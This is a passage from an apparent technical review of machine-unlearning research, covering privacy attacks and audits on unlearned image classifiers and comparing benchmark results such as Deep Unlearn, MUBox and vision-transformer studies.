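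Qian and colleagues included this kind of attack in PrivUB, a benchmark they presented at the AI conference AAAI in 2026. PrivUB covers 21 attacks and defences, ten unlearning methods, 11 datasets and ten models. In one comparison, they deleted data by full retraining, so the unlearning was exact. The attacker had access to the original and retrained models but saw only their predicted labels, not probabilities.

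| Dataset | Basic attack on original model only | Best attack comparing both models |
|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 50.0% | 81.3% |
| Celebrity faces | 53.2% | 68.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 50.5% | 93.7% |

An attacker could sometimes reconstruct the deleted pictures. With access to the output probabilities of both models, the best attack on CIFAR-10 produced pictures with a cosine similarity of 0.97 to the originals, where 1 is a perfect match. A baseline without access to the unlearned model reached 0.64.

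These results are consistent with the (ε, δ) definition, which doesn't cover earlier versions of the model. But they mean that even an ε of zero may not protect someone if an attacker has used the model both before and after the deletion. The risk extends to retained data. *Dual-View Inference Attack* (2025) found that combining the two models' outputs revealed more than either model's confidence alone.

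PrivUB also tests defences, and Qian and colleagues found that existing ones had limited effect.

### Auditing a claimed ε

*Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms* (Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo, 2026) turns membership inference into a formal test of a claimed guarantee. Its auditor calculates a lower bound on the true ε with 95% confidence. If a company claims an ε of 1 and the audit gives a lower bound of 5, the claim is almost certainly false.

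The audit repeats the following steps:

1. Divide a pool of possible forget data into groups, and choose half of the groups at random.
2. Train a model on the retain set and the chosen groups, then unlearn those groups.
3. Show the unlearned model to an attacker, who guesses which groups it trained on and may decline to guess about some of them.
4. Count the correct guesses.

An attacker who learns nothing gets half of the guesses right on average. The auditor finds the smallest ε at which the attacker's actual score would be reasonably probable.

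The simplest case has two groups, one of which the model trained on and then unlearned. With $\delta = 0$, the attacker's chance of choosing the right group is at most

$$\frac{e^{2\varepsilon}}{1+e^{2\varepsilon}}$$

The exponent is $2\varepsilon$ because the guarantee compares each unlearned model with a retrained one, so two unlearned models can differ by twice as much. If the attacker is right 90% of the time over very many runs, $e^{2\varepsilon}$ must be at least 9, and ε at least 1.1. More groups mean more possible answers, so a high score can establish a much larger ε.

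Sarmasarkar and colleagues tested methods without a valid guarantee on a pool of 4,500 CIFAR-100 images, treating each image as its own group. The attacker had to guess about 3,000 of them. The audit used 50 runs to calibrate the attack and 10 to measure it. The pool was a random sample in one version and came from classes mostly absent from the retain set in the other.

| Method | Bound on ε, random sample | Bound on ε, mostly separate classes |
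|---|---|---|
| Hessian-based update | 142.5 | 10 |
| Gradient ascent, then fine-tuning | 79.5 | 86 |
| Fine-tuning | 81.5 | 84 |
| Koloskova and colleagues' noisy fine-tuning | About 0 | About 0 |

These ε values cover the deletion of about 2,250 pictures at once, so they are not comparable with the competition's, which applied to single photographs and could reach only about 6. Divided evenly, a bound of 142.5 is only about 0.06 per picture, but it still rules out any useful guarantee for the whole group.

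The Hessian-based update is Zhang and colleagues' modified Newton step. Sarmasarkar and colleagues say it failed because its proof requires a convex loss, but Zhang and colleagues had designed their certificate for non-convex losses. The certificate depends on constants that they set by hand, which could also explain the failure. The result also depends on the amount of noise. Using five times as much noise lowered the bound to 28.5 and test accuracy from 51% to 42%, while using ten times as much lowered the bound to 0.2 and accuracy to 19%.

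#### What a low bound means

Sarmasarkar and colleagues describe a sharp separation between methods with guarantees and those without. The high bounds are good evidence against the methods without guarantees, but the low bounds are much weaker evidence for the others because the auditors tested those methods under different settings. They tested Koloskova and colleagues' method with six groups of 750 pictures. There are only 20 ways to choose three of the six groups, so even a perfect score in all 100 runs would have given a bound of about 3.2.

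Larger groups can also hide failures from the audit. When the auditors tested gradient ascent with groups of 500 pictures instead of single pictures, its highest bound fell from about 90 to 1.3. They used large groups for the guaranteed methods because the added noise left too little signal in single pictures, and they gave the attacker a stronger way of combining the evidence. Even so, the results for those methods are not directly comparable with results from single pictures.

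The audit also gave a bound of about zero when the noisy method's certified ε was 100,000, a value so high that it guarantees almost nothing. Rewind-to-delete, a second method with a guarantee, returns to an earlier checkpoint, trains from there on the retain set and adds noise. It also had low bounds, but its original model was only about 4% accurate, so there was little to forget. On a small model trained on Shakespeare's plays, even gradient ascent had a bound of 0.17.

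Attacks can therefore refute a claim of unlearning but cannot prove it, because the true ε may be far above the lower bound and a better attack might reveal this. Only a mathematical proof can bound what any attacker could learn, and the bound applies only if the proof's assumptions hold for the model.

### How much should the attacker know?

A common objection is that these attackers know far more than real ones. To run U-LiRA, an attacker must know how the company trained its model and which unlearning algorithm it used, and have similar data and enough computing power to train many shadow models. Sarmasarkar and colleagues' attacker also knows the network's starting weights and the order of the training data. Hayes and colleagues accept that such an attack "may not be realistic in most settings". *Revisiting Privacy Leakage in Machine Unlearning* (2026) separates attacks meant for evaluation,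 which typically assume a powerful attacker, from those meant to show a practical threat.

The usual test also assumes that half of the candidates are deleted examples, which may make the attack look easier than it is. Suppose an attacker checks 100,000 people, of whom 100 had their data deleted. If the attack worked as well as RULI did against SCRUB on vulnerable pictures, it would correctly flag about 12 of those 100 people and wrongly flag about 1,000 others, so nearly 99% of the people flagged would not have had their data deleted.

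Hayes and colleagues reply that privacy is generally a worst-case property. A company that promises to remove someone's data can't choose who will attack the model later. Algorithms may leak, former employees know how the company trained its models, and computing gets cheaper. The attacker may also have a reason to suspect one particular person, and then it matters much less that few people in the general population have had their data deleted.

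The reply is convincing when testing whether a company has kept a promise of retrain equivalence, because the company can run the test itself and already has everything the strong attacker needs. The objection is stronger when a regulator wants to estimate how many people a data leak would harm. Even then, a weak attack is a poor guide unless there is good reason to think real attackers could do no better.

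Hayes and colleagues recommend that anyone proposing an unlearning method state which attackers it should withstand. *Sample-Grained Approximate Unlearning with Provable Per-Sample Bounds* (2026) does this by reporting results for two attackers. One uses ordinary LiRA and ignores the unlearning, while the other uses RULI and knows the unlearning algorithm.

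## Large head-to-head comparisons on image classifiers

The competition did not show whether its best entries would work on other data, or how they would compare with published methods given equal tuning. In 2024, Cadet and colleagues tested both in *Deep Unlearn*, with seven of the top entries, eight published methods and three simple baselines. Others have since compared methods without tuning, on larger datasets and on newer networks, and their rankings often disagree.

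### The design of Deep Unlearn

The five datasets were MNIST (handwritten digits), FashionMNIST (pictures of clothing), CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and UTKFace (faces to sort into five age groups). Cadet and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on all five and a TinyViT on all but UTKFace, which makes nine combinations of dataset and network. TinyViT is a small vision transformer, a network that cuts a picture into patches and learns how to relate them to one another. Both networks have about 11 million weights.

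For each combination, they trained ten original and ten retrained models from the same ten random seeds, then applied every method to all ten original models. The forget set was the same random tenth of the training data throughout. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, that meant deleting 4,250 pictures and keeping 38,250.

Each method got 300 trials to find good settings, in three searches of 100 that started from different original models. The searches minimised

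$$\tfrac{1}{3}\left(|\Delta_{\text{retain}}| + |\Delta_{\text{forget}}| + |\Delta_{\text{validation}}|\right) + |2m-1|$$

where each $\Delta$ is the difference in accuracy between the unlearned and retrained models, and $m$ is the accuracy of a membership inference attack. With the ten final runs, this came to 310 unlearned models per method and combination, or 50,220 in total.

#### The two measures

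Retention deviation adds up how far the unlearned model's accuracy is from the retrained model's, in relative terms, on three sets of data:

$$\text{RetDev} = \left|\frac{a_u(\text{retain})}{a_r(\text{retain})}-1\right| + \left|\frac{a_u(\text{forget})}{a_r(\text{forget})}-1\right| + \left|\frac{a_u(\text{test})}{a_r(\text{test})}-1\right|$$

Here $a_u$ is the accuracy of the unlearned model and $a_r$ that of the retrained one. A perfect match scores 0.

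Indiscernibility is $1-|2m-1|$, where $m$ is the accuracy of an attacker who tries to tell forget-set images from test images using only the model's losses. This is a population attack, meaning that the attacker uses one rule for all images. Indiscernibility is 1 if the attacker is right half the time and about 0.54 if the attacker is right 73% of the time, as with the original ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100.

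This second measure does not account for the retrained model or utility. A network that gave the same useless output for every picture would have the same loss distribution on deleted and unseen pictures of the same classes, so it would score close to 1.

#### Ranking by clusters

Many scores were nearly equal, so Cadet and colleagues grouped the methods before ranking them. For each combination and measure, a clustering algorithm merged the closest scores until three groups remained, which they called best, average and worst performers. They then ranked the methods by how often each was in the best group, and used the average group to break ties.

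They also counted how often each method was on the Pareto frontier, the set of methods that no other method beats on both measures. The last column of the table below gives the average of the published deviations over the nine combinations.

| Method (competition team) | In best group, deviation | In best group, indiscernibility | On Pareto frontier | Mean deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 8 of 9 | 6 of 9 | 3 | 0.05 |
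| Masked Small Gradients (Kookmin) | 8 | 9 | 0 | 0.13 |
| Prune-Reinitialize-Match-Quantize (Sebastian) | 7 | 6 | 2 | 0.09 |
| Convolution Transpose (toshi_k & marvelworld) | 7 | 9 | 3 | 0.07 |
| Knowledge-Distillation-Entropy (Amnesiacs) | 7 | 7 | 1 | 0.07 |
| Confuse-Finetune-Weaken (Seif) | 7 | 7 | 4 | 0.09 |
| Forget-Contrast-Strengthen (Fanchuan) | 6 | 5 | 1 | 0.08 |
| SalUn | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0.08 |
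| Random relabelling | 5 | 6 | 1 | 0.06 |
| NegGrad+ | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0.12 |

Masked Small Gradients ties for first place with fine-tuning on deviation and with Convolution Transpose on indiscernibility. Cadet and colleagues conclude that it is consistently among the best methods, but it has one of the highest mean deviations in the table and is never on the Pareto frontier.

### What the ranking hides

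The conflict comes mostly from ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100. Cadet and colleagues point out that differences between methods are easiest to see on this dataset because networks do much better on its training pictures than on new ones.

| Model | Retain accuracy | Forget accuracy | Test accuracy | Deviation | Indiscernibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 1.00 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.00 | 0.99 |
| Original | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.56 | 0.85 | 0.53 |
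| Forget-Contrast-Strengthen | 0.98 | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.04 | 0.92 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.98 | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.05 | 0.99 |
| Convolution Transpose | 0.99 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.07 | 0.99 |
| Prune-Reinitialize-Match-Quantize | 0.97 | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.32 | 1.00 |
| Masked Small Gradients | 0.91 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.24 | 1.61 | 0.90 |

Masked Small Gradients cut test accuracy from 56% to 38%. Its deviation of 0.71 is close to the 0.85 of a model that has unlearned nothing, and of the 15 methods that ran successfully, only gradient ascent had a higher deviation. Its indiscernibility was perfect because the network gets 38% right on both deleted and unseen pictures, which gives this attacker little information for telling them apart. Sebastian's entry was just as indiscernible and had less than half the deviation.

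Masked Small Gradients still falls in the average group here because gradient ascent did so badly that it formed the worst group by itself. The other 14 methods split into a best group, with deviations from 0.04 to 0.18, and an average group, with deviations from 0.27 to 0.71. Counting group memberships treats the Masked Small Gradients result as one near miss in nine, however much accuracy it lost.

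The groups also aren't comparable across datasets. Judging from the published counts and scores, Convolution Transpose was in the worst group on CIFAR-10 with a deviation of 0.14, because the other methods' scores were close together. On UTKFace, gradient ascent and one other method did so badly that all the other methods were in the best group. These included influence unlearning, which estimates how the deleted examples changed the weights and tries to reverse this. Its deviation was 0.35, the same as the original model's.

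A simple average has the opposite weakness, because a single bad result can dominate it. Without the CIFAR-100 ResNet, Masked Small Gradients would have the third-lowest mean deviation in the table. The Pareto count isn't decisive either, since a method that is a close second on both measures may never be on the frontier. Masked Small Gradients seems to work well usually, but it failed badly on the hardest test for ResNet-18, while fine-tuning had no comparable failure.

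The tuning may have contributed. The search formula counts only a third of each accuracy gap but all of the attacker's advantage. Losing 17 points of accuracy on both the forget and validation sets adds 0.11 to the total, about as much as a rise in the attacker's accuracy from 50% to 56%. The search could therefore favor settings that lose a lot of accuracy for a small gain in indiscernibility. The 300 trials may also have missed better settings.

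#### A target that rewards extra training

The original and retrained models differ in accuracy even on the retain set, which both were trained on. The original TinyViT classified 87% of the CIFAR-100 retain set correctly, and the retrained one nearly 100%. On CIFAR-10, the figures were 92% and nearly 100%. Cadet and colleagues say they trained both with the same settings, so the reason is unclear.

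Retention deviation therefore rewards methods that fit the retain set more closely than the original model did. On CIFAR-100, fine-tuning raised TinyViT's retain accuracy from 87% to nearly 100%. NegGrad+ left it at 84%, which added 0.16 to its deviation, more than half of the total of 0.29. The metric probably makes fine-tuning look somewhat better than it should, though not on the CIFAR-100 ResNet, where the original model already had 98% retain accuracy.

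#### Methods that did not run and images that resist

A method counted as failing on a combination unless it produced a usable model from all ten original models. Fisher scrubbing failed on all nine combinations and influence unlearning on six. Goel and colleagues' two methods change only the last layers. The one that retrains those layers failed on four combinations, and the one that fine-tunes them failed on two. SCRUB and gradient ascent each failed on one.

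Cadet and colleagues also asked whether some pictures are harder to forget than others. They attacked the CIFAR-100 models and counted how many of the ten seeds the attack succeeded on for each deleted picture. For some pictures, it succeeded on all ten seeds against 13 of the 18 methods, though which 13 varied by picture. They conclude that many methods have trouble forgetting the same pictures.

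But the attacker also flagged 10% of the forget set as training data on all ten seeds of the retrained ResNet-18, which had never seen those pictures. If each flag were an independent coin toss, only 0.1% would be flagged all ten times. The likely reason is that population attacks tend to mistake easy pictures for training data, so some of the pictures that seem to resist unlearning may just be easy to classify. A per-example attack would distinguish pictures that resist unlearning from those that are just easy.

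Cadet and colleagues did run one such attack, U-LiRA, against the best methods. They used 640 forget splits with ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and found that Masked Small Gradients and Convolution Transpose resisted it well. They did not run it on CIFAR-100, where Masked Small Gradients did worst.

### Why fine-tuning went from last to first

Fine-tuning had the lowest forgetting quality of any method in the competition organisers' analysis, but it ties for first on deviation in Cadet and colleagues' comparison. Part of this difference comes from the measures used. The organisers compared the distributions of outputs on each photograph, while Cadet and colleagues used averages over the whole forget set, which can hide mismatches on individual photographs. Cadet and colleagues also named two methods as resistant to U-LiRA, and fine-tuning was not one of them, which fits this explanation.

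The measures can't be the whole reason, because fine-tuning had a large accuracy gap in the competition and would have scored poorly on a simple accuracy measure too. On the CIFAR-100 ResNet, its gap was only about a point.

Tuning probably accounts for much of the rest. Fan and colleagues' fine-tuning took less than 6% of the retraining time and barely changed the forget-set accuracy. The tuned version in *Deep Unlearn* took 12% to 23% on ResNet-18. On CIFAR-10 it also lowered test accuracy from 85% to 82%, which suggests that the search chose settings strong enough to disrupt the original weights. Such fine-tuning resembles the "erase, then repair" approach of the competition entries.

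The data differed as well. The competition's forget set consisted of certain people's photographs, while a random tenth of CIFAR-10 has no such structure.

Convolution Transpose, the fifth-placed entry, was in the best group for indiscernibility on all nine combinations, although the organisers could not reproduce it. Swapping the rows and columns of each convolutional filter removes no information by itself, so the forgetting must come from the subsequent training on the retain set, and the result depends heavily on the settings for that training. Cadet and colleagues searched for new settings on each dataset, so their success doesn't conflict with the organisers' failure to reproduce the original entry. The method was also fast, averaging 10.6 times the speed of retraining with ResNet-18, compared with 5.7 for fine-tuning and 5.3 for Masked Small Gradients.

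### MUBox: the same methods without tuning

*MUBox* (Li, Thuraisingham and Wei, 2025) ran 23 methods, including full retraining and SISA, with the settings from each original paper. The team first reviewed 49 papers on unlearning for image classifiers. Only 28 came with code, and only 12 of those had full instructions for running it.

MUBox has six deletion scenarios, from deleting random pictures to deleting poisoned data, and 11 measures of utility, forgetting and cost. Its main results are for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Li and colleagues give no overall ranking because they found that no method worked well in every scenario and no single measure was enough to judge a method.

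The scenario closest to *Deep Unlearn* is the deletion of 1,000 random pictures, or 2% of the training data. The retrained model correctly classified 92.9% of the test set and 90.1% of the deleted pictures. Most methods either left the model almost unchanged or damaged it. Models treated with SCRUB or sparsity-based fine-tuning still classified every deleted picture correctly, and the SalUn model classified 98.6% of them correctly. Convolution Transpose lowered accuracy on the deleted pictures to 68.2%, but test accuracy fell to 65.6%. PGU, a gradient-projection method, had the best balance, with 94.7% on the deleted pictures and 92.8% on the test set.

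The next table applies the formula for retention deviation to both studies' results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Time is the share of retraining time.

| Method | Time, tuned | Deviation, tuned | Time, published settings | Deviation, published settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | – | 0.16 | – | 0.11 |
| SCRUB | 39% | 0.07 | 3% | 0.11 |
| Forget-Contrast-Strengthen | 4% | 0.07 | 4% | 0.12 |
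| SalUn | 6% | 0.08 | 8% | 0.10 |
| Bad Teacher | 2% | 0.10 | 0.4% | 0.10 |
| Repeated-Noise-Injection | 28% | 0.12 | 4% | 0.15 |
| Masked Small Gradients | 15% | 0.08 | 2% | 0.24 |
| Convolution Transpose | 6% | 0.14 | 2% | 0.87 |

All seven methods had a lower deviation than the original model when tuned, but with published settings only SalUn and Bad Teacher clearly did, by about 0.01. The comparison is rough because the forget sets differ in size and the networks were trained differently. But the running times suggest that the competition entries that damage the network first had too little time to repair it. Relative to retraining, Masked Small Gradients ran for about a sixth as long as in *Deep Unlearn*, and Convolution Transpose for less than half as long. Their settings allowed enough time to repair a network that predicts ten age groups, but probably not one trained on CIFAR-10.

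Neither study is clearly the right test. Tuning shows what a method can do, but each trial in *Deep Unlearn* used a retrained model as its target, which someone who needs to unlearn would not have. Published settings show how a method performs without tuning against such a model. Li and colleagues also left out plain fine-tuning and NegGrad+, so their results can't show whether the more complicated methods beat simple ones.

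#### Five attacks, five answers

MUBox includes five versions of a membership inference attack, which use different features of the model's output. Li and colleagues report the share of deleted pictures that each version classifies as unseen. When they used SalUn to delete a fifth of the pictures of one class, this share was 0% for the version that uses only whether the model's answer is correct, and 99.3% for the version that uses the model's confidence in the correct class. For the retrained model, the shares were 6.6% and 13.7%.

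Li and colleagues treat a higher share as better, but 99.3% is a large overshoot under retrain equivalence. A researcher who reported only one attack could present SalUn as a complete failure or an almost complete success, depending on the attack.

### Looking inside the network

All of these measures use the network's outputs or compare its weights. *Are We Truly Forgetting?* (Kim, Cha and Kim, 2025) instead examined the network's features, the numbers it computes for each picture just before the last layer. The study removed 100 random classes from a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet's 1,000 classes, a much larger deletion than in most earlier work.

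Their main tool is centered kernel alignment (CKA). For each network, the tester makes a table of how similar the features are for every pair of pictures, and centres it by subtracting the averages. If $\tilde{K}$ and $\tilde{L}$ are the centred tables for two networks, then

$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\langle \tilde{K}, \tilde{L}\rangle}{\|\tilde{K}\|\,\|\tilde{L}\|}$$

CKA is the cosine similarity between the two networks' tables. It equals 1 if both networks group the pictures in the same way. Reordering a network's neurons doesn't change its table, so CKA avoids one of the main problems with comparing weights.

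Kim and colleagues calculated CKA on three other datasets: household objects, bird species, and a mixture of photographs and drawings. They also measured how accurately those pictures could be classified from the features, by giving each picture the most common label among its five nearest neighbours. The feature score is the CKA between the unlearned and retrained models, multiplied by one minus the gap in their nearest-neighbour accuracy. The output score is the product of one minus the accuracy gap on each of four sets: the training and test pictures of the deleted classes, and those of the retained classes. Both scores are 1 for the retrained model.

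| Model | Forget accuracy | Retain accuracy | Output score | Feature score | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 0.0% | 76.0% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 4,667 |
| Original | 79.2% | 80.1% | 0.05 | 0.81 | – |
| DUCK | 0.9% | 74.6% | 0.96 | 0.85 | 914 |
| Pseudo-labelling | 1.0% | 79.5% | 0.94 | 0.84 | 30 |
| Fine-tuning | 9.9% | 79.5% | 0.78 | 0.81 | 1,201 |
| SCRUB | 1.1% | 67.3% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 330 |
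| SalUn | 10.4% | 19.7% | 0.15 | 0.06 | 34 |

DUCK moves each deleted image's features towards the centre of the nearest wrong class. Pseudo-labelling trains the network to give each deleted image the most likely label from the remaining classes. DUCK has the highest combined score on the two measures, 0.90, and pseudo-labelling is second with 0.89, although Kim and colleagues describe pseudo-labelling as the leader. Pseudo-labelling took half an hour and DUCK about 15 hours.

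The features changed little from the original model's. DUCK raised the output score from 0.05 to 0.96 but the feature score only from 0.81 to 0.85, where the starting values are the original model's scores, calculated from the published figures. Every method left the network's features more similar to the original model's than to the retrained model's. When Kim and colleagues changed only the last layer, the methods with good output scores did nearly as well and ended with similar features. This supports Goel and colleagues' earlier finding that changing the last layer can be enough to pass a test based on deleting a class.

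The original model scores 0.81 partly because deleting random classes changes little. A network retrained without one breed of dog still learns about dogs from the other breeds. Kim and colleagues therefore also deleted the ImageNet classes most similar to those in one of the other datasets, so that fewer close substitutes remained. As they increased the number of deleted classes from 100 to 300, the output scores of DUCK and pseudo-labelling stayed high, but their feature scores fell.

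SalUn's collapse is weaker evidence against the method than it seems, because Kim and colleagues ran it on the forget set alone. SalUn's inventors also train on the retain set, and without that training, most methods that use random labels damage the rest of the network.

The feature score also has a maximum that even retraining may not reach. The reference is a single retrained network, which scores 1.00 because it is compared with itself. A second network retrained with another random seed would score lower, and without knowing how much lower, it is hard to say how bad 0.85 is. CKA is also of little use for small deletions. Kim and colleagues say that removing one picture is unlikely to change the features measurably.

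### Vision transformers

*Benchmarking Unlearning for Vision Transformers* (Zhao, Luca and Triantafillou, 2026) compares unlearning methods on three kinds of transformer. ViT relates every patch of an image to every other patch. Swin compares patches within small windows and merges them step by step, which makes it more like a convolutional network. DINOv2 learns its features from unlabelled images. For each of the three, the original and retrained models start from the same pretrained weights.

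The forget set had 3,000 pictures, 1,000 each from the least memorised, the middle and the most memorised. A picture is highly memorised if the network classifies it correctly only when it was in the training data. Measuring this directly takes many training runs, so Zhao and colleagues used estimates that need less computation. They ran most methods inside the RUM framework, which unlearns the three groups in turn, starting with the least memorised.

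Their main score is

$$\text{ToW} = (1-|\Delta_{\text{forget}}|)\,(1-|\Delta_{\text{retain}}|)\,(1-|\Delta_{\text{test}}|)$$

where each $\Delta$ is again the accuracy gap from the retrained model. A second version, ToW-MIA, replaces the forget-set gap with the difference in how many deleted pictures a population attack takes for unseen. The table gives both scores on CIFAR-100, averaged over three runs.

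| Method | ViT-Small | Swin-Tiny | DINOv2-Small | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.62 / 0.54 | 0.67 / 0.59 | 0.56 / 0.43 | – |
| Fine-tuning | 0.86 / 0.89 | 0.82 / 0.84 | 0.85 / 0.82 | 0.85 / 0.79 |
| NegGrad+ | 0.93 / 0.84 | 0.98 / 0.90 | 0.94 / 0.90 | 0.87 / 0.84 |
| SalUn | 0.90 / 0.71 | 0.87 / 0.75 | 0.83 / 0.84 | 0.70 / 0.70 |

NegGrad+ was the strongest method overall. Without RUM, it also had the highest ToW on all three transformers. With only three runs, some gaps are within the margin of error, such as the one between NegGrad+ and SalUn on ViT. LetheViT, designed for vision transformers, scored 0.85 on ViT, no better than fine-tuning at 0.88.

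Zhao and colleagues say that SalUn struggles to protect against membership inference, but their detailed figures show that it overshoots. On ViT, the attacker classified 41% of the deleted pictures as unseen with the retrained model and 67% with SalUn. SalUn's accuracy on those pictures was only 5 points below the retrained model's, so the random labels it assigns to them probably mainly reduced the model's confidence.

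The ranking of methods varied with the dataset and model. On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, fine-tuning beat NegGrad+ on both scores. On ImageNet images, NegGrad+ led by 0.04 on the small Swin, and the two tied on a larger ViT. A pretrained model also has less to forget on an easy dataset. The ViT retrained on CIFAR-10 without the deleted images still classified 89% of them correctly, so the original ViT had a ToW of 0.89 before any unlearning. A retrained ResNet-18 classified 63% of its own forget set correctly.

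Zhao and colleagues found that unlearned transformers could score well on ToW without their features becoming any closer to the retrained model's than the original model's had been. They infer that successful unlearning doesn't require matching the retrained model's internal features, whereas Kim and colleagues, who had found the same pattern, infer that the unlearning is superficial.

The right measure depends on who has access to the model. If people can see only its outputs, matching the retrained model's outputs is enough, although neither ToW nor ToW-MIA compares outputs image by image. If the company releases the weights or reuses the features for another task, any information about the deleted data that remains inside the model also matters. CKA gives only indirect evidence of this, because features can resemble the original model's for reasons unrelated to the deleted data. Comparing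 a linear probe for the deleted classes with one on a retrained model is a more direct test.

### Which methods do well in more than one study

*Machine Unlearning: A Perspective, Taxonomy, and Benchmark Evaluation* (*Future Internet*, March 2026) tests methods on text, using DistilBERT, a small language model trained to sort news headlines into four topics. It compares full retraining with methods that prepare for deletion during training and methods that change a finished model. It also includes distillation and scrubbing, but these use a retrained model as a guide, so they serve only as upper limits on what unlearning could achieve. The results show trade-offs between accuracy, efficiency and removal, but they don't directly show how image methods rank.

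No method tested in three or more of the image studies did well in every study that tested it. The entries by Seif, Sebastian and Amnesiacs did well in both the competition and *Deep Unlearn*, but the other three studies did not test them. Masked Small Gradients and Convolution Transpose did well in the same two studies but badly in MUBox, so they will probably need tuning on new data.

*Deep Unlearn* ranks fine-tuning above NegGrad+, while the transformer benchmark ranks it below. One likely reason is that a third of the pictures in the transformer benchmark's forget set were highly memorised. On Swin, fine-tuning still classified 87% of the deleted CIFAR-100 pictures correctly, compared with 70% for both NegGrad+ and the retrained model. Both methods are simple and do well often enough that a new method should have to beat tuned versions of each. Cadet and colleagues recommend both as baselines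 and advise against using gradient ascent, which is easy to beat.

The *Deep Unlearn* column in the table shows how many times out of nine a method was in the best group for deviation and for indiscernibility. The MUBox column is for random deletion, and the column for Kim and colleagues uses their combined score for nine methods.

| Method | 2023 competition and later analysis | *Deep Unlearn* | MUBox | Kim and colleagues | Zhao and colleagues |
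|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Lowest forgetting quality | 8 and 6 | Not tested | Fourth | Strong, especially on ViT |
| NegGrad+ | Behind several entries | 5 and 5 | Not tested | Not tested | Strongest overall |
| Sparsity-based fine-tuning | Behind several entries | Not tested | No drop in forget accuracy | Not tested | Among the most robust |
| SalUn | Behind several entries | 6 and 6 | Little forgetting | Seventh, without retain set | Good accuracy match, weak on attack |
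| SCRUB | Accurate but forgot poorly | 4 and 5 | No drop in forget accuracy | Sixth | Not tested |
| Masked Small Gradients | Second place | 8 and 9 | Test accuracy fell to 84% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Convolution Transpose | Fifth place, not reproduced | 7 and 9 | Test accuracy fell to 66% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Forget-Contrast-Strengthen | First place, transferred badly | 6 and 5 | Little forgetting | Not tested | Not tested |
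| Confuse-Finetune-Weaken | Third place | 7 and 7 | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |
| Prune-Reinitialize-Match-Quantize | Fourth place, best forgetting quality | 7 and 6 | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |
| Knowledge-Distillation-Entropy | Sixth place | 7 and 7 | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |

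## Choice of forget set, repeated deletion and cost

The ranking of unlearning algorithms can reverse when only the data they must forget changes. *SUPREME* (Andreou, Lanyon and colleagues, 2026) compared six unlearning methods on 17,534 photographs of 105 celebrities, using ten random seeds. The methods had to forget either every photograph of one celebrity or a random 0.1% of the photographs.

With a ResNet-18, random relabelling did best at removing a celebrity. The network never recognised that person in test photographs after random relabelling, which matches the retrained network, but still did 29% of the time after fine-tuning. When the forget set was random photographs, fine-tuning came closer to retraining. The retrained network classified 88% of them correctly, compared with 91% after fine-tuning and only 39% after random relabelling. Random relabelling pushes the network towards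 wrong answers, which suits removing a whole class but lowers accuracy too far on random photographs.

### Worst-case forget sets

Fan, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenging Forgets*, searched for the forget set that is hardest to unlearn. Three of them had also worked on SalUn. There are far too many possible forget sets to try them all, so they gave each training example $z_i$ a weight $w_i$, which is 1 if the example is in the forget set and 0 if it is not, and solved two linked problems:

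$$\min_{w}\; \sum_i w_i\,\ell(\theta_u(w); z_i) + \gamma\|w\|^2, \qquad \theta_u(w) = \arg\min_{\theta} \sum_i (1-2w_i)\,\ell(\theta; z_i)$$

Here $\ell$ is the loss. The right-hand problem trains a network to have low loss on the retain set and high loss on the forget set. The left-hand problem looks for examples whose loss stays low anyway. The small term with $\gamma$ keeps the search stable. In practice, the search has four steps:

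1. Start with weights that add up to the desired size of the forget set, allowing fractions.
2. Train a network for ten passes on the right-hand problem.
3. Shift weight towards the examples that still have low loss.
4. Repeat about 20 times, then put the examples with the largest weights in the forget set.

Step 3 would normally require working out how each weight affected all the training in step 2. Fan and colleagues avoided this by using only the sign of each gradient in step 2. A tiny change in a weight almost never flips a sign, so they could treat the trained network as fixed when adjusting the weights.

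They then compared methods on a random tenth of CIFAR-10 and on the worst-case tenth. The table gives each method's gap from the retrained network in points, averaged over forget-set accuracy, retain-set accuracy, test accuracy and a membership attack.

| Method | Random tenth | Worst-case tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning the last layer only | 4.36 | 0.08 |
| SCRUB | 9.91 | 0.82 |
| Fine-tuning | 2.00 | 1.37 |
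| Sparsity-based fine-tuning | 2.31 | 1.72 |
| SalUn | 1.89 | 24.51 |
| Random relabelling | 4.38 | 24.88 |

SalUn has the smallest gap from the retrained network when the forget set is random images, and one of the largest when it is the worst-case set. Fine-tuning the last layer leaves almost no gap on the worst-case set, but it may not have removed anything. The retrained network classified every worst-case image correctly, and the attacker identified none of them as unseen, so a method that barely changes the original model will match it on both measures.

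Under retrain equivalence, the "worst case" forget set is close to the easiest case, and it mainly tests whether a method forgets more than retraining would. After unlearning with SalUn, the model still classified 99% of these pictures correctly. Nearly all of its gap from the retrained model came from the membership inference attack, which classified 96% of them as unseen.

The search tends to pick typical examples that the rest of the data makes redundant. On a dataset of celebrity faces labelled by hair colour, it chose many blonde women, a very common combination. On CIFAR-100, networks trained without the worst-case 5% or 10% of the data were slightly more accurate than a network trained on all of it.

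Fan and colleagues suggest that retraining may be the wrong reference if it cannot make a model forget such data. This objection is weaker when the goal is privacy than when it is removing an ability. Fan and colleagues also tried to make an image generator unlearn 10 of 100 combinations of object and painting style. It stopped producing accurate pictures for a random ten but still produced them for the worst-case ten.

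### Memorised and entangled examples

Zhao, Kurmanji and colleagues (2024), in *What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it*, measured difficulty by how much a network memorises each example:

$$\text{mem}(i) = \Pr[\text{correct on } i \mid \text{trained with } i] - \Pr[\text{correct on } i \mid \text{trained without } i]$$

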